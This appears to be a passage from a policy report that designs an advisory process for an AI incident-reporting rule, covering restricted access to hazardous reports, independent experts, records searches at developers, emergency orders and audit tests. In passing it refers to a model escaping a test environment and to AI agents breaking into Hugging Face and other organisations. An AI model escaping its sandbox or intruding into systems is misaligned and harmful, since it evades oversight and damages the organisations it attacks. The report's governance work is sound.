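The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives members of the EU's Scientific Panel of AI experts a fee only when the AI Office has requested a task and appointed them to carry it out, plus travel costs. It provides no fee when members prepare an alert about a dangerous model on their own initiative. This saves money, but experts earn more by answering the regulator's questions than by raising their own. The constructed council therefore pays members for the days they work, whoever chose the subject.

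### Confidential and hazardous information

Advisers on this rule need to read reports of real incidents. Some reports will contain trade secrets, and others will describe how a model escaped from a test environment, which could help an attacker. Developers will tell the regulator less if it publishes everything, but advisers who see none of the reports will have to take the developers' word for what happened.

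The EU gives a few members access to developers' documents on behalf of the whole panel. One member leads each task and up to two others contribute. If the leader wants documents from a developer, at least a third of the panel must agree, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the members working on the task can read the documents, for a limited time and through a secure system. California likewise restricts reports about developers' internal use of their models to officials with a specific need to know.

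The constructed plan uses three levels of access.

| Level | Who can read it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Dates, the kind of incident, the harm, and what the developer changed |
| Council | The 13 members who do not represent companies, provided they have no ties to developers | The full sequence of events and the cost of reporting |
| Restricted | One expert, one civil-society member and one public authority | Details that could help someone repeat the incident |

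Company members cannot have the second level of access, because it would let them read their competitors' secrets. Members read in a supervised room and leave their phones outside. If the room opens two days a week for ten weeks and an official costs €400 a day, supervising it costs €8,000. Security checks on the three restricted readers will take longer to arrange than the room, so the checks should begin before week 1.

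The larger drawback is that most of the council must rely on three readers who cannot fully explain their conclusions. The three should come from different types of organisation and write a joint public statement, or separate ones if they disagree. They can say, for example, that the developer's records were too poor to identify which agent was responsible, without describing what the agent did.

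Companies and officials may also label information hazardous because it is embarrassing. In the EU, the AI Office receives the panel's advice and also decides what the panel may read, though it must give reasons for a refusal. It would be safer to have an official who does not work on the rule make this decision within five working days. The developer would have to say what harm publication might cause, and the restriction would lapse after a year unless someone justified it again. The public record can still be fairly full. The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare break-in, and the dates alone show where the delays occurred.

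### Finding experts without ties to developers

Nobody seems to have counted the frontier AI specialists who have no ties to developers, but there are probably few. The EU bars its panel members, while they serve, from holding any job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. It still appointed 60 people, so a national regulator looking for five should be able to find them if it accepts foreigners. The EU reserves at least four-fifths of its seats for nationals of its member states and closely associated countries, but a small country could not fill its panel under a similar nationality limit.

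For a rule on incident reports, the regulator can also look for experts outside AI, because other industries have decades of experience with reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws lessons from nine case studies of safety-critical industries. Someone who has run a reporting system for aviation may know little about language models, but will know why pilots stop reporting near misses. In this plan, two of the five experts come from such fields. Each needs about three days of briefing, at a total cost of €3,600 for both.

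Government institutes are another source of expertise. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes Britain's AI Security Institute as internationally recognised but notes that its work has relied on voluntary cooperation from developers. An institute that needs developers' permission to test their models may hesitate to recommend something they dislike. A legal right to test models would reduce that problem.

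Excluding everyone who has ever worked for a developer would deprive the regulator of too much knowledge, because former employees know which records a company really keeps. Both current and former employees can serve as witnesses. Former employees can also be members if they no longer hold shares and take no part in decisions about a recent employer. The regulator should keep a reserve list of qualified applicants, as the EU does, so that it does not have to search for a replacement if a member resigns partway through the timetable.

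### Getting evidence that developers hold

Most of the evidence about incidents is in developers' records. GovAI notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only through disclosures by independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies or the companies their agents broke into. When OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A regulator that relies on official reports will therefore underestimate the problem.

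The plan relies mainly on a search of past records. In week 4, the regulator asks each of the four developers on the council to apply the three definitions to its records for the previous 12 months. Each developer reports how many events each definition would cover, gives a few examples and estimates the cost of reporting them all. The regulator can then judge complaints about burden much more easily, because a developer that objects to 5,000 reports a year must show where the number comes from.

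A developer could undercount, so two independent evaluators spend ten days at each company repeating the search on a random sample. At €600 a day, this costs €48,000. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI wants to go further and give evaluators inside companies "employee-like access", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Permanent evaluators would see more, but they might come to share the outlook of the people they work beside, so they should rotate between companies.

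The search will fail if the records no longer exist. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that the European Commission wants companies to track relevant information before an incident, because warning signs are often scattered and easily lost. In week 1, the regulator should therefore ask developers to keep their records from the past year. Under EU rules, a provider investigating a serious incident must also tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the cause, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

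Companies may fear that officials will punish them for whatever the search reveals. The Australian committee proposes "limited-use protection", under which regulators could not impose penalties based on information a company had to hand over, but could still investigate independently. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also recommends protection from legal liability, and penalties for deliberate or negligent misreporting. The regulator could offer limited-use protection for the records search, except where a company concealed an event. Some misconduct may then go unpunished, because officials can't always find the same facts another way.

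Victims and former employees also have evidence. The regulator should interview the companies and agencies whose systems AI agents have entered, and offer private meetings to people who have left developers. Some former employees told the British committee that contracts and financial disincentives could discourage staff from raising concerns. These witnesses may have grievances, so officials should check their claims against the records as well.

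Developers can help with more than raw data. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reports that companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but that details of how they use the agreement are unclear. Their engineers should know which facts in a warning helped them fix something and which only filled up the form, so it makes sense to ask them to test a draft reporting form before anyone has to use it.

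A company may also send the regulator a complete draft of the rule. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of the US Congress. The bill includes a duty to report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic's underlying framework covers only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. That limit would spare smaller rivals, which counts against the suspicion that large developers always want rules that burden smaller ones. But the bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, which might be stricter. A regulator should welcome such a draft as evidence, publish it on arrival and still write its own. The later audit should treat the company's draft as an early document and check which of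 its provisions reached the final rule.

### Revising the rule as the technology changes

Any definition of an AI incident will need correcting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* says there was still no agreed definition in July 2025, and the *Guardrails for growth* committee says regulation must become more flexible to keep pace with the technology.

One option is to leave revision to the legislature. The California State Assembly's analysis of the state's frontier AI law says that the Department of Technology may advise legislators on changing which companies the law covers. This keeps elected politicians in charge, but it could take a year or more. A second option is to make the whole rule expire after three years, which forces a review but leaves a gap if the replacement is late.

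The constructed plan puts definitions, thresholds and the reporting form in an annex that the regulator can revise once a year, after a six-week open call and a council vote. Changes to the duty to report, or to which companies it covers, require the full 36-week process. The annual revision costs €26,400 if the 11 paid members each spend four days on it.

Annual revision also gives companies a regular chance to reopen arguments they lost. A small charity may manage one good submission and have nobody free for the next. Setting the date well ahead will help, as will requiring new evidence from anyone who wants to reopen a settled point. The regulator can supply some of that evidence by publishing how many reports it received, how many led to action and how many incidents it learned about from someone else.

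### A fast procedure for emergencies

Sometimes 36 weeks will be too long. If several models begin to exploit the same flaw, for example, the regulator may need every developer to report such events within a day. The European Commission called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel in October 2026, which shows that advisers can meet outside their normal schedule. To issue a formal alert, however, the panel needs the support of at least 31 of its 60 members, and the AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert.

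For the constructed rule, the emergency procedure has five steps.

1. The regulator writes down the danger, the temporary change it wants and the harm that could occur before the ordinary procedure ends.
2. Within 24 hours it consults five council members, one of each type. The developer involved in the incident supplies facts but does not take part in the discussion.
3. It can then issue a temporary order. Any of the five may attach an objection.
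4. Within 30 days it publishes the order's reasons, the advice and its replies, leaving out hazardous details.
5. The order expires after a year. To keep it, the regulator must complete the full 36-week consultation before then, so it has 16 weeks to decide whether to start.

Two of the five members on call would be an expert and a civil-society representative. Paying these two €150 a week each to be available would cost €15,600 a year. This pays for a quick check by people outside government and industry, but five people cannot represent everyone and may have to decide on poor information.

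The main risk is that officials will call ordinary work urgent. The first step makes this harder by requiring them to name a harm and a date that others can check later. Legislators should also review each order. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that an Australian parliamentary committee has proposed a permanent inquiry that would conduct rapid reviews of new AI regulation when required.

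### Tests that would show the plan failing

The regulator publishes the tests below before week 1 and asks the national audit office to apply them. Setting them in advance stops officials from choosing whichever measures make the result look good.

| What to check | When | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Contact log | Week 15 | Officials met developers more than five times as often as civil-society and affected groups. |
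| Open calls | Weeks 9 and 28 | Non-business interests made up less than 15% of participants. |
| Funding | Weeks 1, 16 and 32 | Businesses and members who depend on developers hold nine or more seats. |
| Paid days | Week 32 | Civil-society members and experts have used fewer than 110 of their 220 days. |
| Opposing requests | Week 36 | Developers won on at least eight of ten provisions where civil society wanted the opposite. |
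| Past incidents | Week 36 | The rule would not have covered the Medicare break-in or the Hugging Face attack, and the regulator has not explained why. |
| Replies | Week 36 | The regulator rejected a recommendation without giving a reason. |
| New incidents | One year after the rule starts | The regulator learned of more than a quarter of known incidents from someone other than the developer. |

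The thresholds are matters of judgement, and another regulator could reasonably choose others. The first four tests produce results while the consultation is still running, so if the log fails its test in week 15, officials can delay the draft and arrange the missing meetings. If members have left most of their paid days unused, the regulator should find out whether they lacked time, received papers too late or concluded that nobody was listening.

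A consultation can fail the test of opposing requests by chance. If each of the ten provisions were decided by a coin toss, developers would win eight or more about 5% of the time. Developers may also have had the better arguments, so a failure is only a reason to examine those provisions closely. The test of past incidents does not depend on who won. In week 1 the regulator lists the incidents that prompted the rule, and in week 36 the auditor applies the final text to each one.

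The final test misses incidents that nobody discovers, so a low number of reports could mean either that few incidents occurred or that developers are not looking for them. The independent evaluators should therefore repeat their ten-day search at each developer after the first year and compare what they find with what the company reported.
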